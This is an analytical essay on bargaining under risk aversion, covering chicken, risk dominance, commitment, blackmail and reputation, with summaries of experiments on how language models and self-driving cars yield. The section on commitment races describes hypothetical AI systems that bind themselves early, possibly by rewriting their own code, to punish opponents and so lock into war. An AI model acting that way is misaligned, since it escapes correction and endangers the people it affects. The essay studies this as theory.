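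The difference arises because a player who rejects an offer gets a later one only if the talks survive, and a cautious player underweights the probability that they will. An agent with the weighting *p*^*α* therefore behaves in this game exactly like an expected utility maximizer with the utility function *x*^(1/*α*). With *α* = 2, it bargains like the square-root player and gets about a third of the pie against a risk-neutral opponent when each rejection is unlikely to end the talks. With *α* = 9, it gets about a tenth under the same conditions.

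Coercion usually works through the danger of breakdown, so an agent that overweights disasters has little protection from it. It would hold its own against an opponent who can only make it wait, but not against one who can make refusal dangerous. Murnighan and colleagues' experiments on risk aversion do not show which kind of caution their subjects had, because both theories predict that caution is a disadvantage when there is a risk of breakdown. Volij and Winter point out that the strict deadline in the experiments created such a risk.

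No simple rule covers agents who don't maximize expected utility. Safra and Zilcha (1993), in *Bargaining Solutions without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, studied a much wider family of preferences and found that an agent's greater risk aversion could help or hurt the opponent. Peters and Köbberling, in *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, found that when agents have curved utility functions and also distort probabilities, these two sources of caution can have opposite effects on the settlement.

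Even within expected utility theory, greater risk aversion can help a bargainer. In an example from Kohlscheen and O'Connell, one player has an outside income and its risk-neutral opponent has none. Both are impatient, and the player with the income discounts the utility of that income along with the utility of the deal, so it loses a lot from delay and gets only 2 percent of the pie. As it becomes more risk-averse, its share rises to about 4 percent, because the utility function in the example then gives the outside income less weight relative to an extra dollar. The standard proof excludes such cases by setting the utility of receiving nothing to zero.

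### When caution is hidden

In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne dropped the assumption that each side knows how cautious the other is. Two parties can produce something valuable over a fixed period, but must first agree on how to share it. They make incompatible demands, say for two thirds of the output each, and can then only decide when to give in. They produce nothing until one of them concedes. From then on, the one who conceded gets one third of the output and the other gets two thirds. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Each party knows the mix of cautious and bold types among possible opponents, but not which type it is facing.

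In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. With these demands, a risk-neutral player needs a 1 percent chance that its opponent will concede during the next hundredth of the period to be willing to wait at the start, while a player with square-root utility needs about a 1.2 percent chance.

Suppose the players on one side become more cautious. In the new equilibrium their opponents must concede faster, or the newly cautious players would not wait. The opponents' own cautious members always give in first, so they are all gone sooner and only bold ones remain. Bold players will wait for a smaller chance of a concession, so the newly cautious side concedes more slowly from that point on, which leaves the bold opponents worse off.

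The effect can be very small. Suppose half the opponents have square-root utility and half are risk-neutral. If everyone on the other side changes from risk-neutral to square-root utility, the risk-neutral opponents' average payoff falls from 35.8 to 35.6 percent of the full output.

A player gains more by seeming cautious. A risk-neutral player averages 33.3 percent if its opponent knows its type. If the opponent mistakes it for a more cautious square-root player, the opponent concedes faster, and the risk-neutral player can get 36.5 percent by never giving in. In Nash's framework, by contrast, a player would want to seem bolder than it is.

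This result is a weak basis for advising anyone to look timid. The opponent is indifferent about when to concede, and it concedes faster to a cautious player only because the equilibrium requires that rate. Someone who believes the other side is timid might more naturally hold out longer. The game also has many other equilibria, including some in which everyone on one side gives in immediately. Osborne favors the one described here because it survives when each side thinks there is a small chance that the other will concede at once. Even in this equilibrium, the result reverses if both parties come from the same population, and a player then benefits when its potential opponents become more cautious.

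### Bargaining in small steps

The theorem also assumes that the parties negotiate over the whole amount at once. Splitting the talks into two rounds already helps the more risk-averse player, and *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* shows that this player's disadvantage almost disappears when there are many rounds, each over a small amount. Any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over a small enough amount, so both players act almost risk-neutral and split the amount in each round nearly evenly.

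With $100 to divide, the share of the cautious player, who has square-root utility, rises from $33 in a single negotiation to about $47 in ten rounds of $10 each, and to more than $49 in a hundred rounds of $1 each. More rounds never hurt the cautious player as long as the opponent's aversion to a gamble of fixed size does not increase with wealth.

The agent with the exponential utility function got only $921 of a million dollars in a single negotiation, but it gets far more if the parties divide the money in small steps. Its attitude to a gamble of a given size does not depend on how much it already has, so if they divide the million $100 at a time, it gets about $44 in every round, or roughly $443,000 in all. In steps of $10, it gets about $494,000.

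These figures depend on the players considering what they have already gained and ignoring the rounds to come. If a failure in the first round also ended the later rounds, a player who looked ahead would see nearly the whole million at stake from the start. The bolder side also has no reason to agree to small steps when a single negotiation would give it almost everything.

Splitting a dispute into small steps does not protect a defender whose opponent can threaten the same disaster at each step. An attacker might demand a port one pier at a time and threaten war over each. Each time it refused, the defender would risk the same war but protect only one pier.

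### Choosing a form of caution

An agent reliably gets a smaller share when it has diminishing marginal utility and the deal is riskless, and designers of a cautious agent have some control over both conditions. They can keep its utility function close to linear over the sums it will negotiate about and let it flatten only above them. Rausser and Simon's result implies that curvature above the settlement does not put the agent at a disadvantage. Designers can also have the agent negotiate in small installments, if its counterparts accept that and a failed round does not put the other rounds at risk.

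Probability weighting avoids the penalty in ordinary negotiations over guaranteed amounts, but it is a poor substitute if the agent will face threats. The theorem does not directly apply to a rule that only limits what the agent may do, such as a ban on starting a war, although an opponent who knows the rule may exploit it.

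## The game of chicken between a cautious and a bold player

In most of the models so far, the parties can exchange offers until they agree or the talks collapse. Some disputes leave no time for that. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other on a narrow road, and each must decide whether to swerve before knowing what the other will do. Each wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The port dispute had the same structure.

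Suppose that when one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other wins 1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash, and the bold driver loses 10 while the cautious driver loses 100.

| | Bold driver swerves | Bold driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Cautious driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −100, −10 |

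The two drivers differ only in how they value a crash, whatever the reason.

### Three equilibria

As in the port dispute, the game has two Nash equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Even a very cautious driver should go straight if the other is certain to swerve. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since each driver would then wish they had gone straight.

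There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomize. Let *q* be the chance that the bold driver goes straight. The cautious driver gets −*q* on average from swerving and (1 − *q*) − 100*q* from going straight. A driver randomizes only between options that are equally good, so

−*q* = 1 − 101*q*,

which gives *q* = 1/100. If *p* is the chance that the cautious driver goes straight, the same condition for the bold driver is

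−*p* = 1 − 11*p*,

and *p* = 1/10. So the cautious driver goes straight 10 percent of the time and the bold driver only 1 percent. The cautious driver wins 9.9 percent of their encounters and the bold driver 0.9 percent. They crash once in a thousand. The cautious driver even has the better average payoff, −0.01 against −0.1.

The cautious driver goes straight more often than the bold one because each driver's probability has to keep the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. The cautious driver is so afraid of a crash that a 1 percent chance of one cancels the attraction of winning. If the bold driver went straight more often than that, the cautious driver would always swerve. The bold driver is indifferent only when the chance of a crash is 10 percent. If the cautious driver's crash payoff fell to −1,000, the cautious driver would still go straight 10 percent of the time,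 but the bold driver would do so only 0.1 percent of the time. Osborne's war of attrition gave a similarly odd result for the same reason, with a side that became more cautious making its opponents concede faster.

The mixed equilibrium is a poor prediction of who yields. In equilibrium, both options are equally good for each driver, so neither has a reason to keep to the required rate. A small error in one driver's estimate can also change what both drivers do. If the cautious driver thinks the bold one will go straight 2 percent of the time instead of 1, going straight is worth −1.02 and swerving −0.02. The cautious driver then always swerves, and the bold driver, once aware of this, always goes straight. If the cautious driver's estimate is half a percent, the cautious driver always goes straight and the bold driver, once aware of this, always swerves.

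The mixture makes more sense as a description of a crowd. If many drivers who all value a crash at −10 meet at random and cannot tell each other apart, going straight is the better choice when fewer than 10 percent of the others do it, and swerving is better when more do. The share who go straight therefore tends to settle at 10 percent. But once people can see that one driver is more cautious than the other, they can treat the two differently, and this 10 percent split becomes unstable.

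### Risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offer a way to choose between the two remaining equilibria. For each equilibrium, they calculate how much each player would lose by departing from it alone, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

In the equilibrium where the cautious driver yields, the cautious driver would lose 99 by going straight (from −1 to −100), and the bold driver would lose 1 by swerving (from 1 to 0). The product of these losses is 99. In the equilibrium where the bold driver yields, the cautious driver would lose 1 by swerving, and the bold driver would lose 9 by going straight (from −1 to −10), so the product is 9. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product, which is the one where the cautious driver yields.

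Rescaling either driver's utilities multiplies both products by the same number, so comparing them does not require weighing one person's suffering against another's. In the port dispute, the product is 500 if the defender yields and 100 if the attacker yields, so the attacker gets the port.

The rule is based on what people do when they don't know which equilibrium the other side expects. Suppose each driver's belief about the other's chance of going straight is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 percent. The cautious driver goes straight only if that belief is below 1 percent, so he does so 1 percent of the time. The bold driver's threshold is 10 percent, so he goes straight 10 percent of the time. These rates are the reverse of those in the mixed equilibrium, where the cautious driver goes straight 10 percent of the time and the bold driver 1 percent.

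Now suppose each driver works out the other's chance of going straight. The cautious driver sees a 10 percent chance that the bold one will go straight, which is far too high, and swerves. The bold driver sees a 1 percent chance that the cautious one will, and goes straight. The slight initial difference in their willingness to go straight is enough to decide the game in the bold driver's favor.

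Zeuthen's rule gives the same result. The cautious driver would accept a crash risk of up to about 2 percent rather than be the only one to swerve, and the bold driver would accept up to about 18 percent.

The product rule does not capture one kind of caution. A driver might value a crash at −10, like the bold one, but overweight bad outcomes using the function *r*(*p*) = *p*² from the background section. This driver goes straight only if the other's chance of doing so is below about 5 percent, instead of 10. The argument from uncertain beliefs therefore implies that this driver yields to an expected utility maximizer with the same payoffs. But the products tie at 9, because they use only the payoffs of outcomes that are certain.

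Risk dominance predicts where players with no shared history would start, but it does not show that a cautious player must lose. A convention such as priority for traffic from the right can override it, and so can a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel. It also assumes that each driver knows how much the other fears a crash. If the bold driver wrongly believes that the cautious one would lose only 10 in a crash, the products in the bold driver's calculation are equal, and risk dominance gives no reason to expect a concession.

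### How language models play

By default, language models usually swerve. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, 379 of which had the structure of chicken. GPT-5.1 wrote the dilemmas from entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. Each model advised both sides separately, so in effect it played against itself.

Both sides swerved in 77 percent of the chicken scenarios, and only one side did in 13 percent. The rest were crashes or responses without a usable choice. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 swerved on both sides 97 percent of the time, but Qwen3 8B, a small open model, did so only 27 percent.

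Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found similar caution across 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including ordinary chicken and a high-stakes version with a costlier crash. The study's risk-taking index is the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option in chicken games, and it was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs. The index combines the two versions of chicken, so it can't be used to tell whether a worse crash made the models more careful. The evidence on the nine frontier models is also thinner, since they played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition.

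The models do not seem to swerve out of kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. DeepSeek V3.2 cooperated on both sides in only 8 percent of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas but swerved on both sides in 93 percent of the chicken scenarios. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 18 and 95 percent. Both models take advantage of the other side when the worst result is tolerable and hold back when it is a catastrophe. In the written reasoning of four models, appeals to preventing catastrophe were more common in chicken than in any other game.

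The story around the game also matters less in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models' success at reaching the best total result fell by an average of 47 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma but rose by 2 points in chicken.

Models that swerve when in doubt will often go straight if they expect the other side to swerve. The researchers added to the scenario either a message in which the other party said it intended to swerve or a binding contract that committed it to swerving. Among the six models in this test, the crash rate rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with the message and to 38 percent with the contract. Going straight would have won against an opponent who really was bound to swerve, but the models crashed because both sides received the same assurance.

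The models went straight more often when the other player's promise to swerve was more reliable, which puts an agent with a reputation for yielding at a disadvantage. Under the payoffs in the matrix, even a cautious player goes straight if the chance of a crash is low enough, and the promise pushed the apparent chance below that level.

These experiments can't show whether a bold model beats a cautious one, because each model played itself and the scenarios gave both sides similar payoffs. Cobben and colleagues did combine different models' separate answers to see how mixed pairs would have fared, but no model had any information about its opponent, so none could adjust to a timid or reckless one.

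### Bold models in mixed company

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open-weight models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters with one another in single rounds of chicken, repeating each pairing 300 times. Of the three versions of IBM's Granite model, the 8-billion-parameter version went straight in 96 percent of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did.

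| Model | How often it went straight | Average score, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | Never | 87.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 96% of rounds | 69.6 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | Never | 87.3 |

The two models that never went straight had the highest scores of all ten, and the reckless one had the lowest. The cautious models must still have given way to the reckless one almost every time they met, because they always swerved and it hardly ever did. The scores average over every opponent, and the reckless model also played against others that went straight.

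In the matrix, a reckless player gains from each cautious opponent it meets, but cautious players do better overall when enough of the population is reckless. Suppose every player values a crash at −10. If 30 percent of opponents go straight, a player who always swerves averages −0.3, while one who always goes straight averages −2.3. If only 5 percent go straight, the averages are −0.05 and 0.45, so the reckless player does better.

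This is little help to a defender facing one particular attacker, because the attacker at the port does not have to face a random selection of other attackers first. Population averages help an agent that has many small encounters with different opponents, such as a trading program or a delivery robot.

### Loss-averse learners

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, come closer to a contest between a cautious player and a bold one, although their players are simple learning programs, not language models. One type represents an AI system and learns which action brings the highest average payoff. The other represents a person, who judges each result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and distorts probabilities. The programs played the chicken game in the matrix above, except that both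 sides lost 10 in a crash.

If the reference point is zero, loss aversion makes a lone swerve feel like −2.25 and a crash like about −17. The loss-averse player would therefore lose 14.8 by crashing instead of yielding, while its opponent would lose 9. The products that risk dominance compares are 14.8 and 9, so it predicts that the loss-averse player yields. This prediction is much weaker than in the original matrix, where the products are 99 and 9.

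The simulations did not support this. Waldner and colleagues ran each one for 50,000 rounds and tried three methods of updating the reference point, based on the player's own recent payoffs, its opponent's, or what it had learned to expect. When the players had no memory of earlier rounds, the loss-averse learner earned more than the expected-utility learner under two of the three methods. When they could remember the last two rounds, both often mixed their actions, and the expected-utility learner had no clear advantage.

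The result is hard to interpret. The paper also describes the loss-averse learner as struggling in the games without memory because it mixed its actions so often. Accidents in the early rounds can determine which equilibrium such learners settle into, and a modest difference in caution may not outweigh them. The reference point also moves, so a player used to losing may stop experiencing a lone swerve as a loss. The simulations are evidence that mild loss aversion need not be a disadvantage, but they provide little evidence about a player for whom a crash is ten times worse than for the opponent.

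A third type of player, which did not learn, produced a much clearer result. It assumed that its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did, so it expected the opponent to swerve if it went straight, and it always went straight. Learners that played against it adapted by swerving. When two of these players met, each expected the other to swerve, and they crashed every round.

### Do cautious models move further?

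In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired language models that differed in their attitude to risk. They instructed copies of Llama 3.3 70B to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Each agent chose one of nine locations to search for food. Locations further along offered larger rewards but a greater chance of capture by a predator. After practicing alone, the agents worked in pairs for 60 rounds, and each pair went to the midpoint of its members' choices.

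In both human and model pairs, the partners moved toward each other. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, by about 0.54 of a step compared with 0.34 for the more cautious one. Among model agents, the cautious partner moved further, by about 0.67 of a step compared with 0.36 for the bolder one. The model result looks like the bargaining disadvantage of cautious agents, with the cautious agent making most of the concessions.

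However, the task Okada and colleagues used was not a game of chicken. Partners who disagreed still went to the midpoint and shared the rewards and losses equally, so neither could threaten the other with disaster by refusing to move. Moving toward a bolder partner may also have corrected excessive caution, since risk-averse agents earned about 7.7 points per round on their own and risk-seeking ones 14.7. Okada and colleagues found that the agents compromised more readily when doing so raised their rewards. The study shows that cautious agents can shift further in a joint decision, but it didn't test whether they give way under threat.

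A direct test would put two models in a game of chicken, make a crash much worse for one of them, tell both about the difference, and count how often each swerves. It would also need to vary whether the more vulnerable model's caution was public. By the risk dominance argument, the difference should matter most when both models have been told about it, and the results with promised swerves suggest that language models would use this information.

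### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are probably the most familiar machines that people expect to be cautious. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball analyzed crosswalks as a game of chicken between pedestrians and cars over who goes first. He argued that pedestrians could step out with impunity in front of cars programmed to avoid risk. Walking in cities might become easier, but the cars would be slow, and fewer people might want to ride in them.

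In this example, the pedestrian is the bold player and the car is the cautious one, even though a collision is far worse for the pedestrian than for anyone in the car. If the payoffs in the matrix described only injuries, the pedestrian would be the cautious player and would yield. People generally do wait for human drivers, who may be distracted or in a hurry.

If a car reliably stops, even a pedestrian who is terrified of being hit will cross in front of it, though a collision would be just as painful. Suppose the pedestrian has the cautious driver's payoffs, with −100 for a collision, and that human drivers fail to stop for someone who steps out 3 percent of the time (an invented figure). Stepping out is then worth −2.03 and waiting −0.03, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in a thousand times, stepping out is worth about 0.9 and waiting almost nothing,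 so the pedestrian crosses.

A player can lose at chicken to someone with much more to fear if its decision to yield is predictable enough. A car with a rule to stop for people can lose this way once people know about the rule, even if the car isn't risk-averse.

Experiments suggest that people would exploit such a machine. *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which participants played economic games, including chicken, with either another person or an AI system. Participants cooperated less with the AI than with a person and took advantage of its cooperation more. Distrust does not explain the difference, because they expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but felt less need to return the favor.

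That supports one part of Millard-Ball's argument, but playing a laboratory game for small payments is very different from stepping in front of a moving vehicle. A better test would compare how often pedestrians step in front of driverless and human-driven cars on the same streets, and track whether they do so more as they get used to the driverless ones. It would have to distinguish pedestrians who deliberately exploit the car's caution from those who are confused about what it will do.

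Cars that yield too readily can have trouble even when nobody is exploiting them. Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, built a text-only driving test for language models that includes a standoff at a T-intersection. The other car will either drive through or brake to let the model's car go, and the model has to work out which from the other car's movements. Always proceeding causes collisions with the cars that drive through, while always stopping leads to deadlock, because a yielding car and a car that never moves can wait for each other indefinitely.

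The successful policy in Kumar's test is to creep forward, watch how the other car responds, and commit only once its driver's intention is clear. In harder versions, a driver who intends to go through may first brake slightly as a bluff. The best of six language models succeeded in 68 percent of episodes on average across this scenario and two others, involving a pedestrian and a highway merge. The models had trouble judging what the other road user intended, which is a different weakness from excessive fear of a crash. The simulator chose the other driver's intentions at random, so the test does not measure whether drivers learn to take advantage of a cautious car.

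Operators have some room to make their cars less yielding. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had made its cars drive more assertively after their excessive caution held up traffic. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction that timid cars would be at a disadvantage, although a hesitant car can obstruct traffic even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

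Assertive driving is only a partial remedy. In the pedestrian example, the car would have to fail to stop more than 1 percent of the time to make the pedestrian wait, and no responsible operator could allow that. The car can still enter a gap sooner, or creep forward while the pedestrian has plenty of time to step back. Against another car, where a misjudgment may mean only a dented fender, the operator can let its vehicle yield less often, provided it still stops whenever someone's life is at risk.

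## Commitment and the usefulness of seeming irrational

A cautious driver loses at chicken because both drivers expect him to swerve. If he throws his steering wheel out of the window, his fear of a crash no longer matters, because he can no longer swerve. Schelling (1956) argued from cases of this kind that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. His paper, *An Essay on Bargaining*, later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

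One of his examples is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

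The bet is a commitment, an observable step that removes or penalizes one's own option to back down. Unlike a bluff, it changes what the buyer would do. The seller can, however, offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people.

### Ways to give up the option of retreat

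Burning a bridge removes the option to retreat. Suppose the defender of the disputed port sends in a garrison that has orders to fight and no ships to leave on. The defender can no longer back down, even though war is still worth −100 to it. The attacker now has to choose between war, worth −20 to it, and backing down, worth 0, so it backs down.

Penalties on retreat are harder for a cautious agent to use. The attacker can make its threat of war credible by staking more than 20, twice what the port is worth to it, on not backing down. The defender would have to stake more than 100, ten times the value of the port, before it preferred war to retreat.

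A party can also commit itself by delegating, because a negotiator who has no authority to make concessions can be stronger than one with full powers. Schelling describes an American delegation whose position Congress has fixed by law. If Congress will not meet again before the talks end, the other government can see no point in pressing the delegates. An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may not seem serious, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

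A response can also be automatic. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver is useless. Time locks on vaults protect bank staff in the same way. Someone who visibly carries explosives may deter an assault better if he has no control over whether they go off.

Cutting off communication works as a bargaining tactic because nobody can yield to a commitment they never hear about. Slantchev (2005), in *Lecture 9*, imagines a driver in a game of chicken who puts on a blindfold. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve, since throwing out his own steering wheel would achieve nothing when the blindfolded driver wouldn't see him do it.

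Finally, a party can stake its reputation. A union that deals with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken it against all the others, while an employer with a single plant has no such argument. This works only if outsiders can see both the opening demand and the settlement, so the employer may insist on secret talks. Defending a principle instead of a number also helps. A union would seem more immovable about an hourly wage of $2.07 if a cost-of-living formula produced that figure.

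### Seen, believed and first

A commitment is useless if the opponent doesn't know about it. Slantchev's example comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. A deranged American general attacks before the Soviets have told the Americans about the machine.

The opponent must also believe that the commitment is real. Massey (2014) points out that if the opponent cannot tell a commitment from a bluff, a player may as well bluff, because a real commitment requires a sacrifice but gets the same response. An opponent who realizes this will take neither seriously. Slantchev adds that when the outcome would be as bad as nuclear war, people tend to keep some way out. If each side assumes that the other has kept one, both may press on until disaster happens.

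To work, a commitment has to come before the opponent's. Schelling borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance", the last moment when someone could have prevented an accident. A successful commitment leaves that chance with the opponent. If the opponent has already committed, a second commitment makes the disaster certain.

This last condition is harder for a cautious agent to meet. Suppose the defender of the port would otherwise have to yield, and fears that the attacker may already have bound itself without the defender noticing. If the defender also binds itself, it gets the port if the attacker is still free and a war if the attacker is not. The highest risk of war the defender would accept in this gamble is the same 9 percent as before, while the attacker would accept up to 33 percent.

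Even when all three conditions hold, people seem to use commitment less aggressively than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of subjects divided €12. One proposed a division and the other could accept or reject it. Rejection left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding and visible commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should commit to €10, because the proposer would then get €2 whether or not they met the demand. Responders actually committed to about half the money.

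When both sides could commit at the same time, both again settled on about half, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. The subjects used commitment mainly to secure an even split. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary negotiations between people, though the experiment didn't involve grudges or stakes as high as €100 million.

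### When both sides bind themselves

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) uses a formal model to show that two rational bargainers may both commit to incompatible demands, even though they know they could lose everything by doing so.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a simple form. Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player privately learns what it would cost to back down. The cost exceeds the value of the pie with probability *q*, in which case the player holds to the demand. Otherwise backing down is free. A player who backs down alone gets what the other side offered. If both back down, each gets the other's offer plus half of the remainder.

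Suppose *q* = 20 percent and each player can demand either 50 or 60 percent of the pie. The table shows the players' average shares, with the row player's first.

| | Other player demands 50% | Other player demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Player demands 50% | 50, 50 | 43.2, 52.8 |
| Player demands 60% | 52.8, 43.2 | 48, 48 |

If both demand 60 percent, both are stuck 4 percent of the time, and then they get nothing. In another 32 percent of cases only one is stuck, and that player gets 60 while the other gets 40. The rest of the time both back down and get 50 each. Each player gets 48 on average, so both would do better by each asking for half. But asking for 60 is the better choice whatever the other player does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

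Dutta shows that whenever *q* is below one half, every equilibrium of this game involves some risk of disagreement. The result depends on backing down being either free or impossible. In another version, the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. A greedy demand then makes the opponent hold out more often, because conceding would leave them too little to justify the penalty. If both players face the same penalty, they always reach agreement.

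In 2011, the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government disagreed over an anticorruption bill. Dutta uses the dispute as an example of a case where what each side would lose by retreating quickly becomes public. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose, and the government gave way.

### Commitment races

In Crawford's game, the rules require bargainers to commit simultaneously. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who can choose when to commit will want to do so as early as possible, before they have thought enough to commit wisely.

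An agent that judges actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. It will also give in to any credible threat, unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever learns of the commitment later. Being first depends on what each side knows when it decides, so an agent can get ahead by refusing to learn about its rival's commitments until it has made its own.

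*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that resolve, early in their development, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Such a war could start over a small disagreement. When the cautious square-root player bargains with its risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives the opponent 67 percent of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the cautious player 38 percent. If each insists on the solution that favors it, their claims add up to 105 percent.

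Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit too early, because each gains individually by moving sooner, though they would be better off collectively if they all learned more first. People rarely have this problem, because they cannot bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not make herself do it, but an AI system might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code.

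No experimental evidence supports this argument, and Kokotajlo presents its claims as weakly held. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution to the problem in April 2025, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. It still offers a method that might stop a small overlap between two commitments, like the 5 percent above, from turning into a disaster. Another idea is a compulsory waiting period before commitments take effect, during which agents could withdraw any that clash. Both sides would have to accept the rule before either had committed to anything.

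### The rationality of irrationality

An agent that cannot bind itself may still profit from seeming willing to carry out a ruinous threat. Strategists call this the rationality of irrationality. In one of Schelling's examples, a man comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a reputation for losing control, so that the staff see no use in threatening them with punishment.

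*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, presents the blackmailer's problem as a payoff matrix. The victim can comply or resist, and if the victim resists, the threatener can punish or accept the refusal. Punishment usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat implausible. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was irrational.

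In his fourth lecture, two weeks later, Ellsberg applied these ideas to the Berlin crisis and the Munich conference. He said the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia had depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*.

In the port dispute, the defender gives in if it sees more than a 9 percent chance that the attacker will fight, so a one-in-ten suspicion that the attacker is crazy is enough. If the defender minded war no more than the attacker does, that suspicion would have to exceed one in three. A pretense of madness too weak to sway a bold opponent can therefore work on a cautious one. Ellsberg doubted that calculations could guarantee success, since both sides' payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, and he called successful blackmail an art.

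Richard Nixon tried to end the Vietnam War by seeming irrational. In 1968 he described what he called his "Madman Theory" to an aide. He wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, couldn't be restrained when angry and controlled nuclear weapons. He expected them to sue for peace within days, but they did not. According to Slantchev, the main difficulty with this strategy is that everyone knows a sane leader could gain by acting mad, so the act is hard to believe.

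### Imitating the obstinate

Pretending to be stubborn can still work if a few people really are that stubborn. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analyze two players who have made incompatible demands and are waiting for each other to give in, while delay makes any deal worth less. Each player is probably rational, but may be an obstinate type that never accepts less than it demanded. A rational player can imitate the obstinate type. The longer it holds out, the more convincing the imitation becomes, because many rational players would have conceded by then.

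Suppose both players demand 60 percent of a pie that loses 1 percent of its value each day. A player who gives in gets 40 percent. A player who waits another day loses 0.4 percentage points but gains 20 if the other side gives in, so a player is willing to wait only if the other side has at least a 2 percent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each rational player gives in at this rate.

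If the first player has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate and the second a 1 percent chance, then at the equilibrium rate of concession, the first player's continued resistance would prove it obstinate after 115 days, and the second's after 230. But in equilibrium, both must reach that point on the same day. If the first player reached it earlier, a rational opponent would have no reason to keep waiting and would concede at once. A rational first player would expect this and stop conceding shortly before that day, so this would not be an equilibrium.

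The second player has to make up the difference by giving in at the start with a probability of 90 percent. If it doesn't give in, the chance that it is obstinate rises from 1 to 10 percent, equal to the first player's. A rational first player gets 58 percent of the pie on average, and a rational second player gets 40 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, neither would give in at the start, and both would average only 40 percent because the rest would be lost to delay.

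In this example, the first player's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It would be the same if the chances were one in 100,000 and one in a million, so a reputation for stubbornness can be valuable even when almost nobody is actually stubborn.

Abreu and Gul's players value money linearly, and a more cautious player would be at a disadvantage in their game. Suppose one player has square-root utility and each player has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. The extra 20 points are worth less to the cautious player relative to what it loses by waiting, so it will wait only if its opponent has about a 2.2 percent chance of conceding each day. An opponent that concedes at that rate would prove itself obstinate after 207 days of resistance, while the cautious player would need 230. The cautious player must therefore give in immediately 37 percent of the time.

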